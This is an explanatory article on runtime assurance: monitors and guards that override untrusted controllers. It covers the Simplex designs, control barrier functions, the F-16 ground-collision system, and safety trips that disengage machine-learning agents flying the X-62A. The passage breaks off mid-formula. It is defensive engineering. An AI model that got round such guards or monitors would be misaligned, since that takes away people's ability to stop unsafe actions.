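# Runtime monitors and guards that block known unsafe actions in autonomous systems

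## What runtime monitors and guards do

A runtime monitor checks an autonomous system while it operates, and a guard blocks, changes or replaces an action the monitor flags as unsafe. Engineers add them to machines whose main controller they cannot fully verify in advance, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle. The main controller can also be a person. On the F-16 fighter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls the aircraft up when the pilot is about to fly into the ground.

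This design approach is called runtime assurance. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe its central idea as separating the enforcement of safety limits from everything else a controller does. Engineers then prove properties of a small guard instead of a large controller, and the proof still holds after they retrain or replace the controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that a guard should raise confidence in a system and does not excuse a main controller that nobody trusts.

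### The parts, and a robot that has to stop

An autonomy stack is the chain of software that turns sensor data or instructions into actions. Perception uses camera, radar or laser readings to estimate what surrounds the machine. Planning chooses a route or manoeuvre, control converts it into commands such as a braking force or rudder angle, and actuation carries out the commands through motors, brakes and control surfaces. Any of these stages can contain a learning-enabled component. *Assured Autonomy*, a programme page from the US defence research agency DARPA, defines this as a component whose behaviour comes from knowledge it acquires and updates through a learning process.

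The monitor applies an exact test, the trigger condition, and when the test comes out positive the guard intervenes. Often it hands over to a fallback, a simpler action or controller that brings the machine to safety. Consider a robot that drives towards a wall at 2 m/s. Its fallback is full braking, which slows it at 1 m/s² and takes hold 0.2 s after the command. During the delay the robot covers speed times delay, vτ, and while braking it covers v²/(2a), where a is the deceleration:

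stopping distance = vτ + v²/(2a) = 2 × 0.2 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4 m

For this robot, the trigger condition is therefore "brake if the distance d to the wall is no more than 0.2v + v²/2". A real monitor needs an extra margin. If it tests the condition every 0.1 s, the robot travels 0.2 m between tests, so the monitor has to trigger at 2.6 m or the robot may be too close to stop by the next test. If the range sensor can overestimate the distance by 0.1 m, the threshold rises to 2.7 m.

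The same formula defines the safe set, the states from which the fallback can still keep the system within its limits. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish this from the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no limit at that instant. They give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It is in the constraint set because it has not yet hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot avoid the crash. Likewise, the robot cannot stop in time when it is 1 m from the wall at 2 m/s. Full braking only reduces its impact speed to about 1.7 m/s. A monitor that tested for contact, or for some fixed short distance, would trigger too late at high speed.

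A safe set is valid only for a particular fallback. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking to 0.5 m/s², the robot needs 4.4 m to stop, and a guard that still triggers at 2.4 m acts too late to prevent a collision.

The robot's safe set can be written in one line of algebra, but the safe set for an aircraft with many interacting variables may be too hard to work out. Engineers then have the monitor repeatedly simulate the fallback from the current state during operation. The monitor checks that the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a state known to be safe, such as at rest. Hobbs and colleagues note that the further ahead the simulation runs, the more sensor noise and model errors distort it.

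### Where the guard sits

Most diagrams of runtime assurance place the guard at the end of the chain, between the controller and the actuators. The guard receives a desired command and sends out an actual command, which is the same as the desired one whenever that is safe. A guard here catches dangerous commands whether they come from faulty perception, a bad plan or a software bug, provided that its own information is sound. But it has the least time to act and no information about what the machine was trying to achieve.

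Guards can also act earlier, on plans or inputs. A guard on plans checks a route before the vehicle starts to follow it, when many alternatives remain. A guard on inputs checks whether data can be trusted. For example, a failure monitor looks for a dead or stale sensor signal and keeps the rest of the system from acting on it. Later guards need this check because they can produce wrong results if they calculate with a wrong distance. Designers can also nest guards. In an architecture for uncrewed aircraft that Hobbs and colleagues reproduce, one guard keeps the aircraft stable, another checks the guidance commands, a third checks that the waypoints are safe, and a fourth checks how the mission planner has allocated tasks.

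### Simplex

The best-known arrangement of these parts is the Simplex architecture, on which Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto worked at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and 2000s, according to Barron Associates' *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*. It has an untrusted controller that performs well, a trusted controller that is simple enough to verify, and decision logic that chooses between them. In a basic version, each control cycle runs as follows:

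1. The untrusted controller proposes a command for the current state.
2. The decision logic predicts the state to which that command would lead.
3. If the predicted state lies in the safe set of the trusted controller, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it does not, the trusted controller's command goes to the actuators instead.

The safety argument is an induction. The system starts inside the safe set, every command that passes the test keeps it there, and the trusted controller keeps it there by the definition of the set. The argument holds whatever the untrusted controller does. The design also needs a rule for handing control back to the untrusted controller. An unlatched design does so as soon as the danger has passed, while a latched design waits for a separate condition, such as a human operator's approval.

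*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts lists. The program has a slow sorting method that engineers have verified and a fast one that they could not verify. The fast method can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or alter any, and a quick check then tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast method exceeds its time limit, the slow method sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct and usually quick.

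Control is harder than sorting, because nobody can check on the spot whether a steering command is correct. In Sha's design, the decision logic therefore rejects only commands that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without confirming that they are correct. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example. It has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which was then more than 25 years in use. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary one could keep it stable.

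Simplex changes what must be proved, but some of the proof remains difficult. Sha requires verification that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works despite the faults its designers assumed. Someone must also produce the trusted controller and its safe set. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that a standard calculation yields both when the system and its limits are linear, but that no direct method exists otherwise.

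### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood and colleagues' decision module checks each fallback plan at run time, so nobody has to verify the fallback controller in advance. The untrusted controller proposes one command. A second untrusted controller builds a sequence that starts with this command and is meant to lead to safety. The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if no state in it breaks a limit and the system could repeat the last command forever without harm. A car that has pulled over and stopped meets this last condition, as do aircraft flying on straight paths away from each other.

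When the module accepts a sequence, it sends the first command to the actuators and stores the rest. If it rejects a sequence or runs out of time, it sends the next command from the stored one. The module therefore always has a checked plan, even when both controllers fail at once.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers output, provided it starts with a safe sequence and the decision module accepts only safe ones. A module that rejected every sequence would also meet that requirement, so they prove a second theorem, on transparency. It states that the guard never overrides the main controller if every command of the main controller leaves a way to safety, the second controller always finds such a way when one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence.

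The tests of Black-Box Simplex were all in simulation. In one, twelve robots crossed a circle to opposite sides. The module rejected the proposed sequence ten times, and all twelve arrived without any two coming closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7. The harder test used simulated F-16s with neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. When three aircraft flew with the networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other; anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen.

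Computing time is a practical obstacle. The aircraft simulation ran on a laptop about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Simulating one minute ahead for fifteen aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers in the trial chose a new command every two seconds. Parallel processors or faster code could make the simulation fast enough. A more basic limitation is that the method depends on an accurate model of the system. Mehmood and colleagues can allow for bounded sensor errors and disturbances by simulating a range of outcomes, but the theorem no longer holds if an error falls outside the assumed bounds.

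### Switching, altering and refusing

Both Simplex designs work by switching, which means the guard discards the proposed command and uses a fallback instead. Switching is easy to analyse but can be rough in use. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that intervenes only by braking as hard as possible. They also warn of chatter, where control flips back and forth at the edge of the safe set and wears out the actuators.

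A guard can instead alter the command as little as safety allows. Hobbs and colleagues call this method active set invariance filtering. In every cycle, the guard solves a small optimisation problem to find the command u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², the squared distance from the desired command, while keeping the system in the safe set. For the robot, solving the stopping formula for speed gives a cap of √(0.04 + 2d) − 0.2 metres per second. The cap is about 1.8 m/s at 2 m from the wall and about 1.2 m/s at 1 m, so the robot slows down gradually, whereas a switching guard would brake hard. The method needs more computation than switching does, and it requires a mathematical description of the safe set, which is often difficult to find.

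The simplest intervention is to refuse a command without replacing it. This suits actions that have not begun. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), a specification for driver-assistance systems, gives the example of a car that permits automatic parking only when the boot is closed, because an object sticking out of the boot could hit something. Refusal works there because a parked car is safe where it is. But a robot already moving towards a wall will keep rolling if its guard only discards the next command.

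### DARPA's "assurance monitors and guards"

The phrase "assurance monitors and guards" comes from Assured Autonomy, a research programme that DARPA announced in August 2017 (DARPA, 2017). The programme started from the premise that safety standards assume a system stops learning once it is in service. Testing alone could not solve this problem. In the presentation *Assured Autonomy*, the programme's manager, Neema (2017), cited a RAND estimate that traditional testing of a self-driving car would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

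Neema built the programme around the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. For a conventional system, the evidence comes from tests, simulations and proofs at design time, and it remains valid during operation. For a system with learning-enabled components, Neema's diagrams show much of the evidence labelled "conditional", with monitors and guards inside the operating system. For example, the claim that the robot stops within 2.4 m depends on its brakes delivering 1 m/s², and a monitor that measures the actual deceleration can report when they no longer do. For a neural network, the condition might be that its inputs still resemble its training data, and Neema listed detecting such shifts among the tasks for the monitoring researchers. Other teams were to supply the conditions to monitor and build assurance cases that a computer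 could re-evaluate during operation.

Monitoring uses computing power that the machine needs for its work. Neema gave bidders for the DARPA programme illustrative targets for this overhead of 50% in the first phase, 30% in the second and 10% in the third, measured against the system's normal use of resources. DARPA also asked bidders to propose their own measures.

### Misses, false alarms and hazards nobody listed

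A monitor can miss a dangerous action, or it can raise a false alarm by intervening when the original action was safe. For a given sensor and test, reducing one type of error tends to increase the other. If the robot's engineers raise the threshold from 2.4 m to 4.4 m, the guard also works on wet floors, but on dry floors it stops the robot 2 m earlier than necessary. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, where designers accept many false alarms because a miss could injure someone, while a false alarm makes people take the stairs.

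These error rates apply to hazards the designers anticipated. The international standard for hazards they did not anticipate is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), which covers vehicles that cause danger even though no part has failed. According to ISO, a second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026. The earlier 2019 specification sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. The table applies these areas to the robot.

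| Area | Scenario | Example | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, safe | A brick wall and a dry floor | Enlarge |
| 2 | Known, unsafe | A wet floor that the engineers have listed but not yet dealt with | Shrink by improving the system or restricting its use |
| 3 | Unknown, unsafe | A glass wall that nobody considered | Shrink by searching, with reasonable effort |
| 4 | Unknown, safe | An untested floor pattern that does not disturb the sensor | None |

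A guard is one means of moving a scenario from area 2 to area 1. It needs a trigger condition, and somebody has to know the hazard to write one. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, describe the corresponding division of work: verification tests the boundary between safe and unsafe in area 2, and validation looks for the surprises in area 3. (The standard's "triggering condition" has a different meaning from the guard's trigger condition: it is the set of circumstances that brings out a weakness in the system.)

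Now suppose the robot measures distance with a laser, and a glass wall stands 2 m ahead with a cabinet 6 m behind it. The beam passes through the glass, and the sensor reports 8 m. The monitor compares 8 m with 2.4 m and lets the robot continue, and the robot hits the glass at full speed. The sensor, the monitor and the brakes have all worked to specification. A more cautious threshold of 4.4 m would not have prevented the collision, and neither would Black-Box Simplex, because its decision module would have simulated a corridor without the glass. The glass wall is outside the guard's coverage, which is the share of dangerous situations that the monitor can recognise and the guard can avert.

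Once the engineers learn of the glass, the scenario moves to area 2. They can then mark the wall on the robot's map, add a rule that keeps the robot out of that corridor, or install an ultrasonic sensor, which picks up echoes from glass. Engineers discover some such scenarios only after release, so ISO 21448 also requires manufacturers to define a process for monitoring their vehicles in the field, according to the summary of the standard in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

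## The F-16 system that prevents crashes into the ground

Controlled flight into terrain is a crash in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. In a fighter, the pilot may be disoriented, fixed on a target, overloaded with tasks or unconscious. Hard turns press the pilot into the seat with several times the force of gravity (g) and drain blood from the brain. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, cite research that puts the resulting incapacitation at 28 seconds. A jet descending at 125 m/s loses 3.5 km of altitude in that time.

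Crashes into the ground account for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) gives the same figures. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, has put the share of losses at roughly half. The two loss figures presumably cover different periods or count different accidents.

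The older remedy is a cockpit warning. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2011), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, explain that this was not enough because pilots switch off systems that warn too often, sometimes misread a warning or fly the wrong escape maneuver, and cannot respond at all if they are unconscious. A Pentagon study in 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous warning systems. Displays that show the surrounding terrain have worked better in light aircraft, although they only help a pilot who is awake and looking at them. In testimony to the US Senate, Viola (2026) credited these displays with cutting the rate of fatal crashes of this type by about 80%.

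Engineers began work on Auto GCAS in 1984, using a radar altimeter to measure height above the ground, and moved to digital terrain maps in the early 1990s. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the Air Force then halted the programme because of a study of past accidents. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the study had left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. After adding them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or could not react, rather than from combat or mechanical failure. In tests that ended in 2010, the system automatically recovered the aircraft 1,670 times on 103 flights without a failure, and it entered service in late 2014.

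### From position to pull-up

In runtime assurance terms, the pilot is the untrusted controller and Auto GCAS is the monitor and guard. The system contains no machine learning, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). During flight, it repeats the first four steps below and continues to the last two only when the trigger condition is met.

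1. It estimates the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and from an inertial system, which tracks movement by measuring acceleration and rotation.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. It looks up the ground under and around that path in a digital terrain map.
4. It compares the two. The trigger condition is that the predicted path comes closer to the ground than a set buffer.
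5. It rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g.
6. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

The path in the second step is the recovery path, not a continuation of the dive. An aircraft can therefore fly straight at a mountain without triggering the system, as long as a pull-up would still clear the summit.

The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* describes an open-source relative of the system that accounts for uncertainty in these steps. The software draws a circle around each predicted point, with a radius that reflects how uncertain the position is, and takes the highest ground inside it. The buffer, a couple of hundred feet, covers errors in navigation, the aircraft model and the map, as well as the height the aircraft loses while the computer works.

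The pilot can override the recovery. According to Shapiro, the system prompts the pilot first and takes over only if the pilot does nothing. The system has full control during the takeover, although *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) explores a smoother alternative on a test F-16.

In 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. The instructor called "recover" three times over the radio, and at about the third call the system rolled the jet level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Shapiro, the student was less than four seconds from impact. The instructor could not tell at first whether the student or the system had flown the recovery, and found out from the cockpit recording.

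### Why avoiding false alarms comes before recovery

The Air Force set three requirements, in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. **Do not impede.** It must leave the pilot free to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and hold close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must pull the aircraft away from the ground.

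Avoiding false alarms ranks above preventing crashes, even though a miss can kill the pilot and a false alarm may only spoil a manoeuvre. This is because pilots turn off systems that keep interrupting them, and a guard can't prevent crashes when it is off. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* gives this as the reason for the second requirement and adds that repeated false pull-ups could distract or disorient a pilot.

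The first requirement matters most when the system's information is wrong. If the sensors that measure the aircraft's orientation have failed, a "pull-up" could steer it into the ground, so the system disables itself when it cannot rely on them. On Qantas Flight 72, for example, a protection function acted on false data and injured people on board. Because this requirement comes first, some preventable crashes will still happen when the system does not act on doubtful data.

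The system activates at the last moment so that it rarely interferes with a pilot who is in control. A conscious pilot who sees the ground will normally pull up before then, so if the system activates, the pilot probably has not noticed the danger or cannot respond to it. To find out how late the system could activate, engineers had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots also rated their anxiety, so that the engineers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. Earlier efforts had measured false alarms by height above the ground, but Niedober and colleagues report that time worked better. Pilots accepted a recovery that started no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, provided that it used much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre.

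Those 1.5 seconds became the error budget for the whole system. Any inaccuracy in the map, the sensors or the predicted path requires an earlier trigger, and the combined allowances must fit within that budget. Altunkaya and Özkol turn the pilots' two criteria into a mathematical definition, under which a recovery is nuisance-free if the aircraft's closest approach to the ground exactly equals the buffer and at least one control command stays at its permitted maximum until that point.

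### How much height a recovery needs

Suppose an F-16 is in a 30° dive at 250 m/s with its wings banked. It is losing height at 250 × sin 30° = 125 m/s. If the roll to wings level takes one second and the dive angle does not change, the aircraft loses 125 m before the pull-up begins.

During the pull-up, the aircraft follows roughly the arc of a circle. At a load factor n of 5, the wings produce five times the aircraft's weight in lift. One of those five offsets gravity and the other four bend the path upwards, which gives the radius:

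R = V²/(g(n − 1)) = 250²/(9.81 × 4) ≈ 1,593 m

The aircraft loses R(1 − cos 30°) ≈ 213 m of altitude as it pulls up from the 30° dive to level flight. The total loss is 125 + 213 = 338 m, or about 340 m. This calculation assumes constant speed and slightly overstates the loss, because gravity opposes the pull fully only at the bottom of the arc. An exact solution at constant speed gives 210 m for the pull-up.

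| Dive angle | Time before the pull-up | Pull-up | Height lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1 s | 5 g | 340 m |
| 30° | 2 s | 5 g | 460 m |
| 30° | 1 s | 3 g | 550 m |
| 30° | 1 s | 2 g | 980 m |
| 60° | 1 s | 5 g | 1,010 m |

The trigger height above flat ground is the height lost plus the buffer. With a 60 m buffer, the 5 g recovery from the 30° dive has to start at about 400 m. The pilots' limit of 1.5 seconds corresponds to 1.5 × 125 ≈ 190 m in this dive, so they would consider a trigger above roughly 530 m too early. A 2 g recovery would have to begin more than five seconds before a 5 g recovery became necessary. In an F-16, a guard that used the 2 g recovery would interrupt much normal low flying.

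### The record

On 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The statement accompanied a contract to fit the system to Israeli F-16s.

Other published counts are lower mainly because they are older. Altunkaya and Özkol cite eight pilots and seven aircraft saved up to 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft when the latest confirmed save was from July 2020. It later counted 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Each count includes one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one of the jets was a two-seater.

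Calling an event a save is a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The 2016 recording is strong evidence for that judgement, although Lockheed Martin notes that the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder. A count of saves also leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. The FAA VAIL Project provides better evidence on those, stating that no F-16 with the system had a crash of this type in more than eight years after its introduction.

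The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes into the ground. This is the developer's estimate, not a success rate measured in service, and the service record is too short to confirm it. Even if the system had prevented 12 out of 12 such crashes, a system with a true success rate of only 78% would do the same about one time in twenty.

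The Air Force used historical accident rates to forecast that the system would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life, according to Shapiro. It has already saved 12 aircraft and more than 10 pilots.

### What lies outside its coverage

Some crashes begin in states from which the aircraft cannot recover. An F-16 that enters the 30° dive at 300 m is already outside the safe set, because a 5 g pull-up needs 340 m. The predicted path is also meaningless if the aircraft cannot fly the manoeuvre because it has stalled or is spinning.

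Errors in the terrain map can also make the system fail. If the map shows a ridge 100 m too low and the buffer is 60 m, a recovery that clears the mapped ridge by exactly 60 m would fly the aircraft into the real ridge 40 m below its top. If the map shows the ground too high, the system can pull up when there is no danger. Landing leaves another gap in protection, because the system has to let the aircraft approach the ground.

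*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) combines such failures in a risk ratio. The ratio is the total number of crashes the design cannot prevent, recoveries that fail and crashes the system itself causes, divided by the number of crashes expected without the system. Suppose 100 crashes would happen without it. If the design cannot prevent five of them, three recoveries fail and the system causes one new crash, the ratio is 0.09. A ratio above 1 would mean that the system made flying more dangerous. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a reason to count the crashes a safety system causes as well as those it prevents.

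Auto GCAS also does not prevent collisions with other aircraft. Mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, and the Air Force has lost an average of one F-16 a year to them.

### The combined system and other fighters

To prevent collisions between aircraft, the same developers built an air collision avoidance system, Auto ACAS, and combined it with Auto GCAS to form the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS). It tracks nearby aircraft and steers away only at the last moment, so pilots can still practise close combat. The Air Force Research Laboratory successfully flight-tested it in 2017.

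Auto ICAS needs a data link through which aircraft exchange position, speed and altitude, because these change constantly and can't be stored on board like a terrain map. The link used in the 2017 tests was not suitable for service, and the laboratory later said the lack of a fast, encrypted link was the only technical gap keeping the system out of use. It expected the F-35 to have the same problem. The Pentagon projected that the combined system would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots across the F-16 and F-35 fleets by 2040.

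Auto GCAS reached the F-35 in 2019. It was originally planned for around 2026, according to the Monch Group. Lockheed Martin expects it eventually to protect more than 3,200 F-35s, and the F-35 programme office estimates that it will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet.

The US Navy is adopting the system later. In October 2024 an EA-18G Growler, an electronic-warfare jet, crashed into terrain near Mount Rainier, killing both crew members. According to Navy budget documents quoted by Aviation Week, Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades. In September 2026 Aviation Week reported that the Navy would begin fitting the system to Super Hornets and Growlers. For older Hornets, the Navy has tested a related system that also takes control before impact (Briggs, 2026, *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*).

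### Light aircraft

A small propeller aircraft flies slowly and can turn tightly, but it cannot pull up as sharply as a fighter, and certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. The open-source design therefore predicts three escape paths: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It intervenes only when all three come too close to the ground, and then flies the one that stayed clear longest. This lets the guard act later than if it predicted only a straight climb.

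In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to about 26% of fatal accidents in general aviation, which is mostly small private aircraft. They tested a NASA system on a simulated Cessna 172 in more than 60,000 random situations, and it prevented 98.45% of collisions. Many of the failures occurred near stall speed or in very mountainous terrain.

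They then ran the system on position records from more than 8,000 real Cessna flights around Van Nuys airport in California. It would have intervened unnecessarily at least once on 34% of them, mostly near airports, even though the software already suppressed activations in zones around runways. In one month's data, this suppression raised the share of flights without an activation from 40% to 66%, but it still left 1,819 activations in about 930 flight hours, or nearly two an hour. The method may have caused some of these, since the researchers had to estimate the aircraft's bank angle from position data and ignored the wind.

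LeClair and colleagues flew an experimental version on a light aircraft for 61 hours and reported few false alarms, including during low flight and near airports. They propose a target of one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours in cruise and no more than one per ten hours in continuous low flight over mountains. Sixty-one hours is too short a test to show that a system meets the cruise target.

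## Limits on the X-62A test aircraft: disengaging and blending

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, uses to test flight-control software. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft. In the base's *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A*, the school's chief test pilot, William Gray, says almost a thousand students and staff have used it to practise flying simulated aircraft with dangerously poor handling.

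Since December 2022, the school has also let machine-learning agents fly the X-62A. These agents are programs, trained in simulation, that read the aircraft's state and issue flight commands. The X-62A suited them because it already had a guard against bad software.

### Safety trips

The guard is a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s. The guard monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to a human safety pilot.

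This resembles the Simplex architecture, except that the fallback includes a pilot. The automatic part only has to steady the aircraft, and the pilot then decides what to do next. Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022) explains that the experimental software runs alongside the original flight control computer. An ordinary F-16 control system is therefore still available when a trip disengages the agent. The safety pilot can also disengage the software by hand.

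Engineers gave the aircraft new computers and software in 2022 so it could run machine-learning models, but they left the trips unchanged. Gray told The Air Current that this mattered because the agents were completely unproven. He said every AI flight had been "low risk", meaning "no greater than just normally flying an F-16". The trips support that judgement only for the limits they monitor. The safety pilot has to notice anything dangerous that an agent does within those limits.

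A trip also takes time to work. Gray, who flew as a safety pilot, described the experience as disconcerting because the situation seems to keep getting worse at first, then slowly improves. The trip therefore has to activate some way before the aircraft reaches the true limit. According to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), such trips confine a test aircraft to part of its flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly.

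### Agents that change within hours

The first AI flights took place on 1–16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights for two programmes. The laboratory's own agents fought a simulated opponent at long range, while agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme practised dogfighting against simulated opponents. Engineers could swap one programme's agent for the other's in minutes, and could update an agent with flight data and fly the new version within hours. An official on the laboratory's programme called the design of the safety trips key to this speed. The trips do not depend on how an agent works, so engineers did not have to re-verify them after each change.

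The agents had learned in a setting where breaking the aircraft had no consequences. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they won all five simulated fights against human pilots before anyone had trained them to follow safety rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the programme added the aircraft's structural limits to the training before the live flights. The trips were a backup in case an agent had not learned those limits well enough.

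In September 2023, an agent flying the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or almost 5,000 per flight. The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, which would leave a safety pilot almost no time to react to a wrong turn.

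Kohler reports that during these fights the test pilots never had to use the manual switch that disengages the agent. This is good evidence that the agents behaved acceptably, but it does not show how often the automatic trips activated.

Newer agents have since flown on the X-62A. According to The Aviationist, a Lockheed Martin agent for evading missiles flew more than 100 test points (individual planned trials). *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 agents used an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the regular fleet.

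### Sets that the aircraft never has to leave

A safety trip takes control of the aircraft away from the agent, so it interrupts any test that involves flying close to a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, by Andrew Singletary, Max Cohen, Tamas Molnar and Aaron Ames, describes a filter called Guardrails that lets an aircraft fly along its limits. As the safety margin shrinks, the filter blends more of a safe command into the pilot's command.

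A set of states is **forward invariant** under a controller if the system, once inside the set, stays there for as long as that controller is active. For the robot that drives towards a wall, the safe set is forward invariant under full braking, but not under a controller that holds the speed at 2 m/s, because the robot will eventually be too close to stop.

A set is **control invariant** if at least one permitted controller makes it forward invariant. The robot's safe set is control invariant, but its constraint set is not, because it includes states from which no controller can prevent a collision.

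### The usual filter

Many filters describe such a set with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter keeps the system inside by limiting how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly h may fall, and on the boundary h must not fall at all.

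Suppose a robot can change its speed instantly, and h is its distance from a wall in metres. Driving towards the wall at speed u gives ḣ = −u. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5h, so the robot may drive at up to 1 m/s when it is 2 m away and up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. At 1 m, the filter cuts a request for 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s and leaves a request for 0.4 m/s unchanged.

With several controls, this condition becomes the constraint in active set invariance filtering, which changes the desired command, here k_d, as little as safety allows:

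minimise ‖u − k_d‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Such a problem, with a squared objective and linear constraints, is called a quadratic program, and a computer can solve it quickly. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter of this type that keeps an aircraft away from other aircraft and behind a geofence, a boundary it must not cross. They tested the filter in simulation.

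A suitable h is hard to find for an aircraft. The pilot's stick changes the aircraft's roll and load, these change its direction, and the direction affects how quickly the distance to a geofence changes. If h is simply that distance, the stick command does not appear in ḣ, so the designers have to build a more complicated function whose derivative includes it.

The problem above allows any command u, including one that no aircraft could carry out. Molnar and colleagues explain that the formal guarantee is lost if engineers cap the resulting command, or if they add the control limits to the problem and relax the safety condition so that a solution always exists. More advanced methods can handle these limits, but the researchers tuned their controllers until the commands stayed reasonable in simulation.

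### Building the safe set from an escape manoeuvre

Guardrails avoids the problem of control limits by starting from a manoeuvre that the aircraft can perform. This manoeuvre, the **backup controller** k_b, is the filter's fallback. On the X-62A it is a level 180° turn to the left or right, whichever is shorter. The turn takes the aircraft away from a geofence, and its constant altitude keeps the aircraft between a floor and a ceiling.

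The method also needs two functions. The first, h, is the margin to the operating limits, such as the height above the floor. If there are several limits, h is the smallest margin. The second, h_b, is zero or positive once the aircraft reaches the backup set, a small set of states in which the backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely. On the X-62A, these are the states in which the turn is complete.

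The filter then simulates the turn from the current state x for T seconds. With φ_b(θ, x) as the predicted state after θ seconds, it calculates:

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ T of h(φ_b(θ, x)) }

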